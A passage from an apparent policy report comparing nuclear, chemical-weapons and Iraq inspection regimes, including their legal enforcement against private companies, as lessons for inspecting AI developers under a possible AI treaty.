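Most of the 47 have little or no nuclear industry. According to The Korea Times' *Nuclear safeguards must be strengthened, not compromised* (2026), 55 of the 65 non-nuclear-weapon states with nuclear facilities have accepted the Protocol, and the exceptions include Iran, Saudi Arabia, Egypt and, as of August, Syria. Argentina and Brazil, which both run nuclear power plants, do not appear in the IAEA's *Conclusion of Additional Protocols* (2024). Belarus, which also has a nuclear power plant, signed its Protocol in 2005 but had not brought it into force by the end of 2024. Iran signed in 2003 and applied the Protocol for some years without ratifying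 it, most recently until February 2021. Israel and Pakistan never joined the NPT, so the agency inspects only particular facilities there.

Some states with very small nuclear stocks also have an old exemption that suspends most reporting and inspection even while their safeguards treaty is in force. Thirteen states still had it in mid-2025, and the IAEA says it can no longer draw any safeguards conclusion about them.

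Saudi Arabia has obtained lighter inspection terms than those of the Additional Protocol. The United States has negotiated a nuclear cooperation agreement with it that does not require the Protocol. The inspection terms use the Protocol's notice periods of 24 hours and two hours but apply them only to declared sites, according to *UN nuclear watchdog chief*, a Reuters report in the Times of Israel. The Protocol reaches beyond declared sites because Iraq had hidden a nuclear programme. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, called the Saudi terms "very satisfactory" for this particular agreement, and diplomats said the agency's Board later approved them.

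The Korea Times article, written before the terms were public, argued that a country with peaceful intentions has no legitimate reason to reject the Protocol. Grossi's defenders could reply that short-notice visits to declared sites are better than the ordinary rules, a reasonable defence if Riyadh would never have accepted more. But the next government to negotiate can ask for the same terms. Grossi was also running for UN secretary-general at the time and needed the United States not to veto him.

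### The narrower American Protocol

The NPT allows the United States to keep nuclear weapons, so it has no duty to accept safeguards. It offered to let the IAEA inspect civilian facilities anyway, partly to reassure other countries that inspections would not put their nuclear industries at a disadvantage. It signed an Additional Protocol in June 1998, which took effect only in January 2009, after the Senate had consented and Congress had passed an implementing law.

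According to the foreword to the Model Additional Protocol, as quoted in Veritas' *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s) Between State(s)*, states that had to conclude a safeguards agreement under the NPT must include all the model's measures in their Protocols. The nuclear powers may choose which measures to accept. The United States adopted nearly the whole model but added an exclusion. It does not have to apply the Protocol where this would give the IAEA access to activities of "direct national security significance", or to locations and information associated with them. It also has its own right to use managed access around such activities.

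The US government decides what the exclusion covers, and the IAEA cannot appeal. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the IAEA must notify the government at least 24 hours before a visit, and the Commerce Department then informs the site's owner. The department can also send a team to help the owner identify national security information before the inspectors arrive.

This exclusion does little harm to nuclear safeguards, because the United States is already known to have nuclear weapons, but it would matter much more in an AI treaty. American developers do some classified work with the government, so the US government could claim that much of their most advanced research has direct national security significance. An AI agency would then have the least access in the country where access was most important. China's Additional Protocol is narrower than the American one and mainly provides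 information about its nuclear dealings with other countries, so China would have little reason to offer an AI agency more.

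## Challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention's formal inspection powers go further than the Additional Protocol's. The convention bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. Since it took effect in 1997, any member state has been able to demand an inspection of any place on another member's territory. The treaty gives no privileges to the great powers, although American law lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds.

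### Routine inspections of declared plants

Most inspections are routine. Each year governments declare to the OPCW which plants handle certain chemicals or make large amounts of others. Many of these plants belong to private companies that make products such as pesticides and plastics. Inspectors visit some of them to check that the declarations are accurate, usually with two to five days' notice.

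Managers first brief the inspectors for up to three hours. According to India's National Authority CWC, which handles these visits for the Indian government, inspectors may then question staff and read records, and they have a right to unimpeded access to the site within their mandate.

The OPCW carried out 241 industry inspections a year before the Covid-19 pandemic, according to India (2025), which wanted it to return to that figure. The OPCW (2025) has budgeted for 210 inspections in 2026 and 241 in 2027. Members had declared more than 5,000 industrial sites by 2014, according to the American Chemical Society (ACS). At 241 inspections a year, visiting each site once would take about 20 years. In practice, inspectors go more often to plants that handle the more dangerous chemicals and rarely visit many others.

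A government with a secret weapons plant would simply leave it off the list, so the Convention also provides for challenge inspections.

### A government's request

Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention (*Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*) lets any member state request a challenge inspection of "any facility or location" in another member state. The OPCW's staff cannot start an investigation themselves, as the director-general reminded members in the *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025). The IAEA, by contrast, decides for itself where to ask for complementary access. An AI agency modelled on the OPCW could act on a suspicion only if one government was willing to accuse another.

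A state that suspects another of violating the convention should first try to settle the matter by asking it questions, which the other state must answer within ten days. But the accusing state can request a challenge inspection without asking questions first.

*The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002) describes a workshop at which 28 experts worked through a fictional case. In the case, the United States suspects an imaginary country of making nerve agents at the Chamberlain Facility, an undeclared chemical complex. A worker has told an American doctor that the plant made "gas warfare agents". The United States has also intercepted a telephone call in which two managers argue about a shortage of chemicals for a defence ministry order, and infrared images show unusual activity at night.

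The American request has to name the accused state, the point of entry, the size and type of the site, and the treaty provisions the state may have broken. It must also include "all appropriate information" behind the suspicion. The United States can hold back the exact location until the director-general needs it to notify the accused state, which gives that state less time to clean up the site. The director-general then picks a team with no nationals of either country and gives the accused state at least 12 hours' notice before the team lands.

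### The vote to stop an inspection

The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection within 12 hours of receiving the request if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the scope of the Convention. Stopping it takes the votes of three quarters of all members, or 31. Neither the accusing state nor the accused state may vote. In the workshop's scenario, the United States has a seat on the Council, so 40 members could vote, and the inspection would go ahead if ten of them abstained or stayed away.

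According to Trapp (2019), in *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, the Council normally needs the votes of two thirds of its members to decide a matter of substance. If that rule applied to approving a challenge inspection, 14 members could prevent one by not voting. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which is not yet in force, does require approval by at least 30 of the 51 members of its council.

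Many governments would rather not take sides between two others, especially if one is powerful, and the Convention's rule counts their silence as consent to an inspection. The rule also saves time. The Council could not judge within 12 hours whether a state had broken the treaty, so it considers only whether the request is an abuse. After the inspection, it can reconsider whether the request was an abuse and decide whether an accuser that misused its right should pay some of the cost.

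An AI treaty could borrow this rule. Neither the United States nor China would then have a veto over inspections.

### From the airport to the site

Part X of the Verification Annex, the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* rules, sets these deadlines for a site that the state has not declared:

| Deadline | What must happen |
|---|---|
| 12 hours after the inspectors land | The state starts recording every vehicle that leaves the site |
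| 24 hours after landing | The state accepts the perimeter in the request or proposes another |
| 36 hours after landing | The state has brought the inspectors to the perimeter |
| 108 hours after landing | The state lets them into the site |
| 84 hours after access begins | The inspection ends, unless the state agrees to extend it |

The perimeter is the line around the area that the inspectors want to examine. The state can propose a different line, but it must enclose the whole requested area, so the state cannot leave out a sensitive building. A wider line can still keep inspectors at a distance while the two sides negotiate. If they have not agreed after 72 hours of talks at the site, the state's line becomes final, but the state must still give access to the requested area.

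Meanwhile, the inspectors can film the exits and take samples of air, soil and waste water in a strip up to 50 metres wide outside the site perimeter. They can also inspect departing vehicles, within limits that they negotiate with the state. They may not search people who leave on foot or in their own cars.

Counting the 12 hours' notice, a state could have five days to prepare before inspectors enter the site. Even in that time, the traces that nerve agent production leaves in pipes and soil are hard to remove. Evidence at an AI developer would be much easier to destroy or remove. Staff could delete logs remotely or carry a model's weights past the inspectors on a small drive. An AI treaty would need shorter deadlines and an immediate order to preserve records, like the one the European Commission gave Nuctech.

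An inspection could also start late. By the end of May 2025, 51 of the 193 members had not designated points of entry for inspectors, and 20 had not given adequate information about visas, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat’s Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). The Convention requires members to settle both matters in advance.

### Managed access and the report

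Once inside, the inspectors negotiate what they may see and do. The state must allow "the greatest degree of access", subject to its constitutional rules on property and searches. As under the Additional Protocol, it can protect secrets but may not use this right to hide a breach. Besides covering equipment and logging off computers, staff may:

- remove sensitive papers;
- limit the analysis of samples to whether chemicals on the treaty's lists, or what remains of them, are present;
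- let inspectors choose only some of the buildings at random;
- in exceptional cases, admit a single inspector to part of the site.

If the inspected state withholds full access, it must try to address the suspicion in another way, for example by lifting part of a cover or letting inspectors look in from a doorway.

Because the treaty lists the substances that matter, inspectors can limit their analysis of samples to those substances and check for a nerve agent without learning a chemical company's recipes. An AI inspector would have no comparable list of forbidden contents to look for in a model's weights.

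British officials tested the procedure at government sites and concluded that no building was too sensitive for some form of access. That is encouraging, but Britain was inspecting itself and had good reason to want the exercise to succeed. Tucker also reports that the inspectors grew suspicious when their hosts seemed too helpful.

The team must send a preliminary report within 72 hours of returning to its base. The inspected state receives a draft of the final report within 20 days of the inspection and can ask the OPCW to keep confidential information out of it. The final report is due within 30 days and goes to every member. It must describe how much access and cooperation the state granted, so all members learn of any obstruction.

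The inspectors report facts, and the Council decides whether the state has broken the Convention. If the state does not correct the violation, the members' annual conference can suspend some of its rights or recommend joint measures against it. The Council or the conference can also refer a grave case to the UN Security Council.

### Why no government has requested one

According to the OPCW, no government requested a challenge inspection between 1997 and July 2025, and none appears to have done so since. By 2002 the United States had repeatedly accused Iran of breaking the Convention, and Cuba had accused the United States of breaking it at the Guantánamo Bay base, but both accusers chose not to request an inspection.

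Fear of retaliation may be one reason no country has ever requested a challenge inspection. A state that demands access to a rival's military site can expect a demand in return. This is a serious concern for countries with many secret facilities, but it doesn't explain why countries with little to hide have never used the right. In an AI treaty, the concern would be strongest in the United States and China, which would probably also know the most about each other's laboratories.

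A request can also reveal how the requesting state got its intelligence. The accused state receives a copy, and in the Chamberlain case it might learn that the Americans were listening to its managers' calls and that a worker had talked to a foreign doctor. The United States could leave out such details, but the request would then be weaker. Information about an AI laboratory would often come from an employee, and a detailed request might identify that person.

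The accuser also risks an inconclusive inspection, after which the accused state could claim to have been cleared. Tucker thought inspectors were unlikely to find a "smoking gun" and more likely to find a pattern of anomalies.

In 2017 inspectors visited Syria's Barzah research centre, near Damascus, twice under a special Council decision and saw no breach. The United States, Britain and France bombed it in April 2018, calling it part of Syria's chemical weapons programme. Inspectors found traces of a listed chemical when they returned that November, and Syria still had not explained them satisfactorily more than a year later, according to the United Nations (2020). *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the three countries should have requested a challenge inspection instead of bombing. An inspection would have been a more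 lawful response, but the earlier visits suggest that it might have settled little.

Trapp also describes gentler options for governments: informal clarifications, technical help and Council decisions that set targets for a state to return to compliance. He thinks these worked well until the use of chemical weapons in Syria. A country that suffers a chemical attack can also invite the OPCW to take samples on its own territory, as Britain did after Russian agents used a nerve agent in Salisbury in 2018. The OPCW's staff have produced three reports confirming violations along the front line in Ukraine, according to the UK government's *Statement to the 110th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*.

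These alternatives are probably the main reason no state has requested a challenge inspection since 2013. The main disputes have concerned attacks, and investigators could learn a lot from victims and samples without entering the suspect's military sites. The alternatives explain the Iranian case less well, because the question there was what a state was making in secret. Fear of exposing sources or of finding nothing seems a more plausible explanation in that case.

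The absence of challenge inspections could also be a sign of success. The OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2022) calls these inspections "key deterrent elements" of the Convention, and a government might well refrain from building a secret plant because any other member could demand to inspect it. But the threat did not deter Syria, and it becomes less credible the longer nobody uses it. The Arms Control Association (2021), an American research and advocacy group, urged members to set a precedent by requesting an inspection.

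### What the OPCW did in Syria instead

Syria joined the Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus. On 27 September that year the Executive Council set special terms for destroying its weapons, and the Security Council made them binding in Resolution 2118. Inspectors could visit any site that another member linked to the weapons programme, unless the director-general thought the visit unwarranted. This let other governments direct inspectors to a suspicious site in Syria without using Article IX.

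*Chemical Security Is National Security* (Koblentz, 2026) recounts that the OPCW verified the destruction of Syria's declared stockpile by 2014, but that President Bashar al-Assad continued to use chemical weapons. In 2014, the director-general created a Fact-Finding Mission to establish whether attacks had involved chemical weapons. It had no mandate to say who was responsible (International Peace Institute, 2017).

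In 2015 the Security Council set up a joint UN–OPCW team to identify who was responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. The team blamed the Syrian government for several attacks, and Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed the team's renewal in 2017. In June 2018 the OPCW's members voted 82 to 24 to let the organisation identify attackers itself. Its Investigation and Identification Team reported in April 2020 that the Syrian air force had carried out three chemical attacks on the town of Ltamenah in 2017.

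Syria refused to cooperate with the team, which relied on interviews, samples, satellite images and expert analysis. In March 2026 Russia's envoy objected that the experts had not visited the scene of a 2016 attack at Kafr Zita and that naming culprits went beyond the OPCW's mandate, according to TASS's *Russia calls for ending activities of OPCW Investigation and Identification Team*. The first objection has some merit, although Syria's refusal helped cause the lack of site visits.

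The members suspended Syria's voting rights in April 2021. The Council restored them by consensus on 9 July 2026, according to Abdulghany's *The Restoration of Syria’s Institutional Rights*. By then rebels had overthrown Assad, and the new government was helping inspectors look for what he had hidden. The British Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties* reports that in August the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 chemical munitions. The earlier missions had established who carried out several of the attacks, but the OPCW needed a cooperative government to find and destroy the remaining weapons.

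## How inspection treaties are made binding on private companies

Syria's new government could let inspectors into its predecessor's weapons stores because it controlled them. For a private factory, a government needs legal power over the owner, who never signed the treaty. In some countries a ratified treaty automatically becomes national law, but governments there usually still need a statute because treaties rarely set penalties for managers who refuse entry. American courts will not enforce most inspection treaties against private parties until Congress passes an implementing law.

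### What states must put into law

Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention requires each member state to prohibit everyone on its territory from doing what the treaty forbids states to do, and to set criminal penalties for violations. The ban must also cover the state's citizens abroad. States with plants to declare must also have the legal power to give inspectors access and require plant staff to support them, according to the OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025).

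Every member must also name a national authority, the office that deals with the OPCW on the government's behalf and with the companies themselves. The Indian government's explanation of its implementing bill, reproduced by Indian Kanoon, lists this office's duties as collecting companies' data, checking declarations, coordinating inspections and protecting confidential information.

In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court threw out the conviction of a Pennsylvania woman prosecuted under the US law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention. She had spread irritant chemicals on the car, door and mailbox of her husband's lover, and the Court did not think Congress had meant the law to cover such a local crime. The Court left in place *Missouri v. Holland* (1920), which lets Congress pass the laws needed to carry out a valid treaty.

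### A routine inspection of an American chemical plant

If the OPCW selects a privately owned pesticide plant in Ohio for a routine inspection, it notifies the State Department, the American national authority. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998, in Title 22 of the U.S. Code, the department must send written notice to the plant's owner and its manager within six hours, or as soon as possible after that. The notice gives the reason for choosing the plant, the dates and the inspectors' names.

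Officials then ask for consent, which the owner may withhold "for any reason or no reason". If the owner refuses, the Commerce Department can ask a federal judge for an administrative warrant, a court's permission for a regulatory inspection. The judge normally hears only the government's side. Under the U.S. Code, the judge must promptly issue the warrant if an official swears that the plant is subject to routine inspection, that the OPCW chose it by the proper procedure and that the visit stays within the Act's limits. The Act limits most plants to one routine inspection a year. The government does not have to show that the company has done anything wrong.

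An FBI agent accompanies the inspectors, but staff from the federal environmental and workplace safety agencies are not allowed to. This may partly reassure a manager who fears that a chemical weapons inspection will lead to a pollution case, but the Act also requires the government to share what it learns with other federal agencies that need it to enforce any other law.

Inspectors may examine records, equipment and vehicles related to compliance. They may not examine research, pricing or personnel data unless the Convention requires it. An AI law that copied these rules would need to drop the protection for research data, since a developer's test results and training records are largely research. The Act also forbids sending samples to a laboratory outside the United States, although the Convention lets the OPCW use laboratories it has approved in other countries.

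An owner can withhold consent without committing an offence, but wilfully obstructing an inspection is illegal once the Act authorises it. The U.S. Code sets a civil penalty of up to $25,000 for each day, before any adjustment for inflation. A person who knowingly obstructs the inspection also risks a year in prison, and a federal court can order compliance. A large AI developer could easily pay $25,000 a day, about $9 million a year, so prison and a court order would be more serious threats.

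Challenge inspections are harder to enforce. If the owner refuses, the US government needs a criminal search warrant, which requires probable cause to believe that someone has broken the law. The accusing state may have held back its best evidence to protect its sources, so a judge could refuse a warrant for an inspection that the OPCW's Executive Council had allowed to go ahead. The Convention partly allows for this by making access subject to a state's constitutional rules on searches.

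### A visit by the IAEA

The 2006 law that implements the American Additional Protocol also requires written notice, followed by consent or a warrant, but it never requires a criminal warrant. Under the U.S. Code, the government can get an administrative warrant by showing probable cause to believe that a company's report was wrong or incomplete and that the place holds evidence of this. It can also get one by showing that it chose the place under a general plan with neutral criteria, without suspecting anyone.

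The Protocol sometimes allows inspections on two hours' notice or less, which may be too little time to get a warrant from a judge. In that case officials may enter without consent or a warrant, as far as the Constitution allows. Congress left the courts to decide that limit.

American officials must accompany IAEA inspectors at all times. The law bars inspectors who are nationals of countries that the United States lists as sponsors of terrorism, and it prohibits anyone from giving the IAEA classified information. The penalty for obstruction is again up to $25,000 a day.

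Belgium, Canada, Germany, Japan and Spain opposed American efforts to strengthen the draft Protocol until President Clinton promised to apply the new measures, including inspection visits, as fully as possible in the United States (Hirsch 2004, *The IAEA Additional Protocol*). Countries with AI developers would probably ask for a similar promise.

### The president's power to refuse

Under the chemical weapons Act, the president may deny a request to inspect any facility in the United States if the inspection "may pose a threat to the national security interests" of the country. The president must use this power consistently with the aim of eliminating chemical weapons, but the Act sets no procedure for reviewing the decision. No president has had to decide whether to refuse a challenge inspection.

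The Convention contains no such exception. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state cannot use its own law to justify breaking a treaty. A president who refused a valid request would therefore put the United States in breach of its treaty obligations, even though the refusal was lawful under US law.

Unlike the chemical exception, the national security exclusion in the American Additional Protocol was negotiated with the IAEA. In *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement* (2002), the State Department told the Senate that the agency "knows and accepts" that some American nuclear activities will stay outside its reach. A refusal under the exclusion does not break the Protocol. Other countries can also see the exclusion before they decide what to accept themselves, whereas Congress added the chemical exception 18 months after the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect.

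### Constitutional limits and model weights

Congress had constitutional reasons for including warrants and compensation in these laws. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, and in *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978) the Supreme Court applied it to safety inspections of ordinary businesses. The owner of an Idaho plumbing and electrical firm had turned away an inspector who had no warrant, and the Court ruled that the government needed one. It set a lower standard than in a criminal case, allowing officials to get a warrant by showing that they had chosen the firm under a neutral plan. The nuclear law's wording closely follows this ruling.

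The Supreme Court has exempted a few closely regulated industries, such as liquor and firearms, from the warrant requirement because their owners can expect inspections. AI development is hardly in that position today, so an American law on AI inspections would probably need warrants. These should not be hard to get, since a plan to test every model trained above a certain amount of computing power, for example, would be a neutral basis for a warrant. If an agency ordered the developer to hand over a copy of the weights instead of entering its offices, the order would resemble a subpoena, which needs no warrant. The developer could still ask a court to review the order before complying.

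The Fifth Amendment protects people from having to give evidence against themselves. Companies do not have this right, and an employee who holds company records cannot use it to withhold them. The right would therefore do little to help a developer avoid handing over its model weights. It would matter more in interviews, where an engineer who had hidden a test result could refuse to answer.

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires the government to pay for private property that it takes for public use. This protection would matter most for model weights. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about a pesticide company's data, the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can count as property, but that a company has no claim if it hands over data in return for permission to sell a product, knowing that the government may disclose the data. A developer with an unreleased model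 has not asked for permission to sell anything, so this reasoning would apply less well to it.

Testing a model on the developer's own computers would probably not count as taking the developer's property. Copying the weights is more likely to, because much of their value depends on nobody else having them, even though the developer would keep its own copy. If copying does count as a taking, the U.S. Constitution generally entitles the developer to payment but does not let it refuse.

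The U.S. chemical weapons Act shows how such a claim might work. It lets a company sue the United States if OPCW inspectors reveal or take its secrets without authorisation. The company must notify the government a year before suing, so that the government can first seek a remedy through diplomacy. If the company then makes a plausible case, the government has to disprove it. The court considers, among other things, how valuable the secret was and whether similar technology appeared elsewhere within a reasonable time after the inspection.

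That last test would be difficult to apply to AI because competing laboratories often release similar models within months of one another. A developer could point to a rival's new model as evidence of a leak, and the government would struggle to prove that the rival had worked independently. The claim could be worth billions of dollars. The Act also requires sanctions of at least ten years against foreign inspectors whose conduct causes the United States to lose such a case, which might discourage experts from joining an inspection team.

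Another clause forbids the government to make anyone waive constitutional rights for the purposes of the Act in return for a federal contract or benefit. If an AI law had the same clause, the government could not require developers to consent to inspections as a condition of selling to it.

### Euratom's direct rights over companies

Six European governments took a more direct approach in 1957, when they signed a treaty that puts duties on companies themselves. The treaty created the European Atomic Energy Community, or Euratom, whose members are now the same as the EU's. Under the treaty, anyone who runs a nuclear installation must describe it to the European Commission and keep records of the nuclear material there.

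European Commission inspectors have access at all times to the places, data and people they need in order to check nuclear material. Officials from the host state may accompany them but may not delay the inspection. If a company refuses, the Commission asks the president of the EU's Court of Justice for an order, and the president must decide within three days. When delay would be dangerous, the Commission can issue the order itself and seek approval afterwards. National authorities must then ensure that the inspectors get in. The Commission has no comparable inspection power for AI models.

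The Commission can also punish the company directly, with sanctions ranging from a warning to withdrawal of the company's nuclear material. It can also put a company under outside administrators for up to four months, and did this in August 1990 to Advanced Nuclear Fuels, a fuel maker in Germany. An appeal suspends such a sanction, so the Commission asked the Court to enforce it at once, according to a court order reproduced by Lexploria.

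Euratom's powers do not cover material that a state has set aside for defence, an exception that matters mainly in France. They also depend on states' willingness to give a common institution authority over their companies, and few governments outside Europe have agreed to anything similar.

Euratom and the IAEA inspect many of the same plants. When governments were negotiating the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Soviet Union objected that Western Europe would in effect be inspecting itself. The solution was a joint safeguards agreement between the IAEA, Euratom and the Euratom members without nuclear weapons, in force since 1977. Companies send their material accounts to the European Commission, which checks them and passes them on. The IAEA then verifies Euratom's findings, partly by taking its own measurements, and draws its own conclusions. The two bodies duplicated much of their work at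 first, but since 1992 they have shared equipment, laboratory analysis and inspection tasks.

France, as a nuclear power, opens only some of its plants to the IAEA. Techniques de l'Ingénieur, a French engineering reference work, reports that European Commission inspections in France far outnumber the IAEA's. It describes France, rather than the company, as the party inspected in both cases. That is fair for IAEA inspections but understates the Commission's power, since the Commission can sanction the company itself.

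### States with missing or outdated laws

Most countries rely on national laws to bind companies, and many of those laws are incomplete. By July 2025, 130 of the Chemical Weapons Convention's 193 members had told the OPCW that their laws covered all the basic measures. Another 36 had laws covering some of them, and 27 had reported no law. Every member except Somalia had named a national authority, which is much easier than passing a statute.

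The basic measures do not include a power to let inspectors in. Only 118 states reported full powers to do so, 12 reported partial powers, and the remaining 63 reported none. Progress has been slow, since 95 states already had full powers in 2013.

These figures depend on what governments report. The OPCW usually keeps a state's old entry if the state does not reply, and only nine of the 27 states without a reported law answered its latest request. The number of states reporting rules on plants' first declarations fell from 177 in 2013 to 159, probably because some governments corrected earlier answers. Some states' laws may therefore be better or worse than the figures suggest.

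Many of the states without access powers probably have no plants to declare, so the lack of these powers does little harm to routine inspections. It would matter more in a challenge inspection of an undeclared site. Officials could try to persuade the owner or use ordinary police powers, but an owner who went to court might win. A government that wanted to keep the inspectors out could also cite its lack of a law as the reason.

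Even the United States was late in passing a law to implement the Chemical Weapons Convention. The treaty took effect in April 1997, but Congress did not pass the law until October 1998, and inspections of private American plants began only in 2000. For the Additional Protocol, Congress passed the implementing law before the United States ratified the treaty, so officials could carry it out by the time it bound the country.

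National laws can also fall behind the treaty they implement. In 2019 the Convention's members added the Novichok nerve agents to the list of controlled chemicals. By July 2025 the change had legal effect in 82 states, and 12 more were amending their laws. The other 99 had not acted or had not told the OPCW. Some countries avoid this problem with a law that refers directly to the treaty's list. An AI treaty with technical thresholds would need such laws even more, because the thresholds would change faster than a list of chemicals.

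## Refused and obstructed inspections in Iraq, 1991 to 2003

In October 1991 the UN Security Council gave Iraq 30 days to pass a law banning its citizens and companies from weapons work prohibited under the disarmament regime. Iraq had still not done so in December 1998, according to *The Iraq Crisis* (Butler, 1998). Richard Butler led the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) at the time. The Council had created UNSCOM after the 1991 Gulf War to rid Iraq of chemical weapons, biological weapons and long-range missiles.

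The missing law made little practical difference, because nearly everything the inspectors wanted to see belonged to the Iraqi state. UNSCOM and the IAEA's teams in Iraq had the right to go anywhere in the country at any time, which is more than the nuclear and chemical treaties allow. Iraq still kept inspectors waiting, emptied buildings before they arrived and eventually shut them out.

### A mandate backed by sanctions and force

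A coalition led by the United States drove Iraq's army out of Kuwait in February 1991. *United Nations Security Council Resolution 687* (1991) set the ceasefire terms. Iraq had 15 days to declare its chemical and biological weapons, its missiles with a range above 150 kilometres and its material for nuclear weapons. UNSCOM would inspect the declared sites and any others it chose, and the IAEA would deal with the nuclear programme. UNSCOM did not have to wait for one government to accuse another, as the OPCW must before a challenge inspection.

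Iraq accepted the Security Council's terms in April 1991 and soon began hiding equipment. According to the UN's summary of *Security Council resolution 707 (1991)*, the Council demanded "immediate, unconditional and unrestricted access" to sites, equipment and records in August. In October, the Council approved long-term monitoring in *Resolution 715 (1991)* and confirmed that UNSCOM could keep adding places to inspect and fly over.

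The Council also had means of pressure that the IAEA lacked when North Korea turned it away in 1993. It kept its embargo on Iraqi oil and promised to lift it once Iraq had disarmed. The ceasefire depended on Iraq accepting the Council's terms. The American and British governments argued that a serious breach would revive the Council's 1990 authorisation to use force, but Russia, China and others disagreed.

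### The car park and the Agriculture Ministry

In June 1991 inspectors tried to stop vehicles carrying calutrons, machines that enrich uranium with magnets, and Iraqi personnel fired warning shots into the air. The inspectors later found the equipment and had it destroyed.

In September 1991 an IAEA team found a large collection of papers on Iraq's nuclear weapons programme. Iraqi officials took some of them back, so the inspectors refused to give up a second set. Iraq would not let them leave with it, and they spent four days in the car park. According to UNSCOM's *Chronology of Main Events*, Iraq gave in after the president of the Security Council threatened enforcement action. The Council also made clear that UNSCOM alone decided which documents, sites and materials it could inspect, so Iraq could not refuse by calling something irrelevant.

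In the next major standoff, on 6 July 1992, Iraq refused to let a team into its Agriculture Ministry. UNSCOM had reliable information that officials kept weapons archives there. The Security Council called the refusal a material breach, but Iraq held out for more than three weeks before admitting a team with no nationals of the countries that had fought it. According to a United Nations chronology, the evidence inside was consistent with officials having removed material during the wait.

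In January 1993 Iraq barred UNSCOM from flying its own aircraft into the country. American, British and French aircraft bombed sites in southern Iraq, and Iraq let the flights resume. In these early years the Council usually got Iraq to comply, although in 1992 it took too long to secure the archives.

### The 1996 procedures for sensitive sites

According to a US Department of Defense paper, by the summer of 1995 UNSCOM had essentially concluded that Iraq had met every requirement except those on biological weapons. In July Iraq admitted that it had run an offensive biological programme, but denied turning the results into weapons. In August Hussein Kamel, who had directed the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. Iraq then blamed him for hiding information, handed over a mass of documents from a chicken farm, and admitted that it had made biological weapons.

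UNSCOM now began investigating the people responsible for the concealment. Rolf Ekéus, the Swedish diplomat who then led it, told journalists that the organisations hiding the weapons also guarded Saddam Hussein and his family (United Nations, 1996). Inspectors therefore had to enter the offices of Saddam's guards, in the same month that Iraq broke up a CIA-backed coup plot. Saddam had reason to keep foreigners out of those offices even if they contained no weapons.

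In March 1996 Iraq delayed teams for up to 17 hours, and in June it refused them entry altogether. The Council demanded access on 12 June, and Iraq refused another team the next day. Ekéus went to Baghdad, where Iraq promised immediate access to all sites in exchange for UNSCOM respecting its "legitimate security concerns". At sites Iraq declared sensitive, Iraqi officials would stop all movement while a few inspectors went in first. The Department of Defense paper suggests that Ekéus accepted this because he saw no other way to make Iraq comply.

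The arrangement resembled the managed access in the nuclear and chemical treaties, but it worked badly. The Independent reported that Iraq blocked a team less than a month later. In September 1997, inspectors waiting to enter a sensitive site filmed people moving files, burning documents and tipping ash into a river. The delay, meant to protect unrelated secrets, had given Iraq time to remove evidence. Butler wrote in 1998 that the limited procedures had not allowed effective inspections.

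### The presidential sites

The Council was also becoming less united. In October 1997 five members, including France, Russia and China, abstained on a resolution that threatened further sanctions. Six days later Iraq demanded that all Americans working for UNSCOM leave. The timing suggests that Iraq saw an opportunity in the split, although it had complained about American inspectors before. The Council responded unanimously with a travel ban on obstructive officials. Iraq expelled the Americans anyway, and UNSCOM temporarily withdrew most of its other staff. They returned a week later, after Russia arranged a deal.

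By December 1997 Iraq was refusing access to "presidential" sites, which the Security Council had never exempted. In January 1998 it stopped the work of an inspection team led by an American, Scott Ritter, and called him a spy, according to Deseret News' *Chronology of events in Iraq crisis* (1998). The dispute led to the largest military build-up in the region since the Gulf War, Leklem (1998) wrote in *UNSCOM Completes First Inspections at 'Presidential Sites'*. Kofi Annan, the UN secretary-general, flew to Baghdad and signed a memorandum on 23 February.

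In the text, which Annan (1998) sent to the Council in his *Letter dated 25 February 1998 from the Secretary-General*, Iraq again promised unrestricted access, but senior diplomats would accompany the experts at eight named presidential sites. The Council endorsed the deal and warned of the "severest consequences" if Iraq broke its promises, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iraq-Kuwait*.

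The visits took eight days. Inspectors entered all 1,058 buildings, found most of them empty and discovered nothing prohibited, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. Ends Visits to Presidential Sites in Iraq*. Baghdad said this disproved the American and British accusations. But Charles Duelfer, the American who led the experts, wrote that the visits had not been a search and that Iraq had had over a month to prepare. His report, which the UN published in *Letter dated 15 April 1998 from the Secretary-General* (Annan, 1998), also noted that the two sides had not settled whether inspectors could keep coming back. The threat of war had got inspectors into the palaces, but the visits might have been more informative if Iraq had not known about them in advance.

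### Withdrawal and bombing in December 1998

On 5 August 1998 Iraq stopped cooperating with disarmament inspections and said it would not resume until the Council agreed to lift the oil embargo, according to a White House timeline. The Council would lift the embargo only after Iraq had disarmed, and Iraq insisted that it already had. Iraq also had reason to doubt that compliance would end the sanctions, because in March 1997 Madeleine Albright, the US secretary of state, had said the United States did not agree that they should end just because Iraq had given up its prohibited weapons.

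Iraq ended all dealings with UNSCOM on 31 October. The Council unanimously demanded that it reverse the decision, and on 14 November, with American strikes imminent, Iraq promised full cooperation. UNSCOM resumed work three days later.

Butler reported on 15 December that Iraq had cooperated with most monitoring visits, but had answered only one of UNSCOM's requests for documents and had obstructed an inspection at a Ba'ath Party headquarters. Inspectors found other buildings emptied before they arrived. Butler concluded that UNSCOM could not do its disarmament work. The IAEA reported that week that Iraq had cooperated enough for the agency to complete its own tasks.

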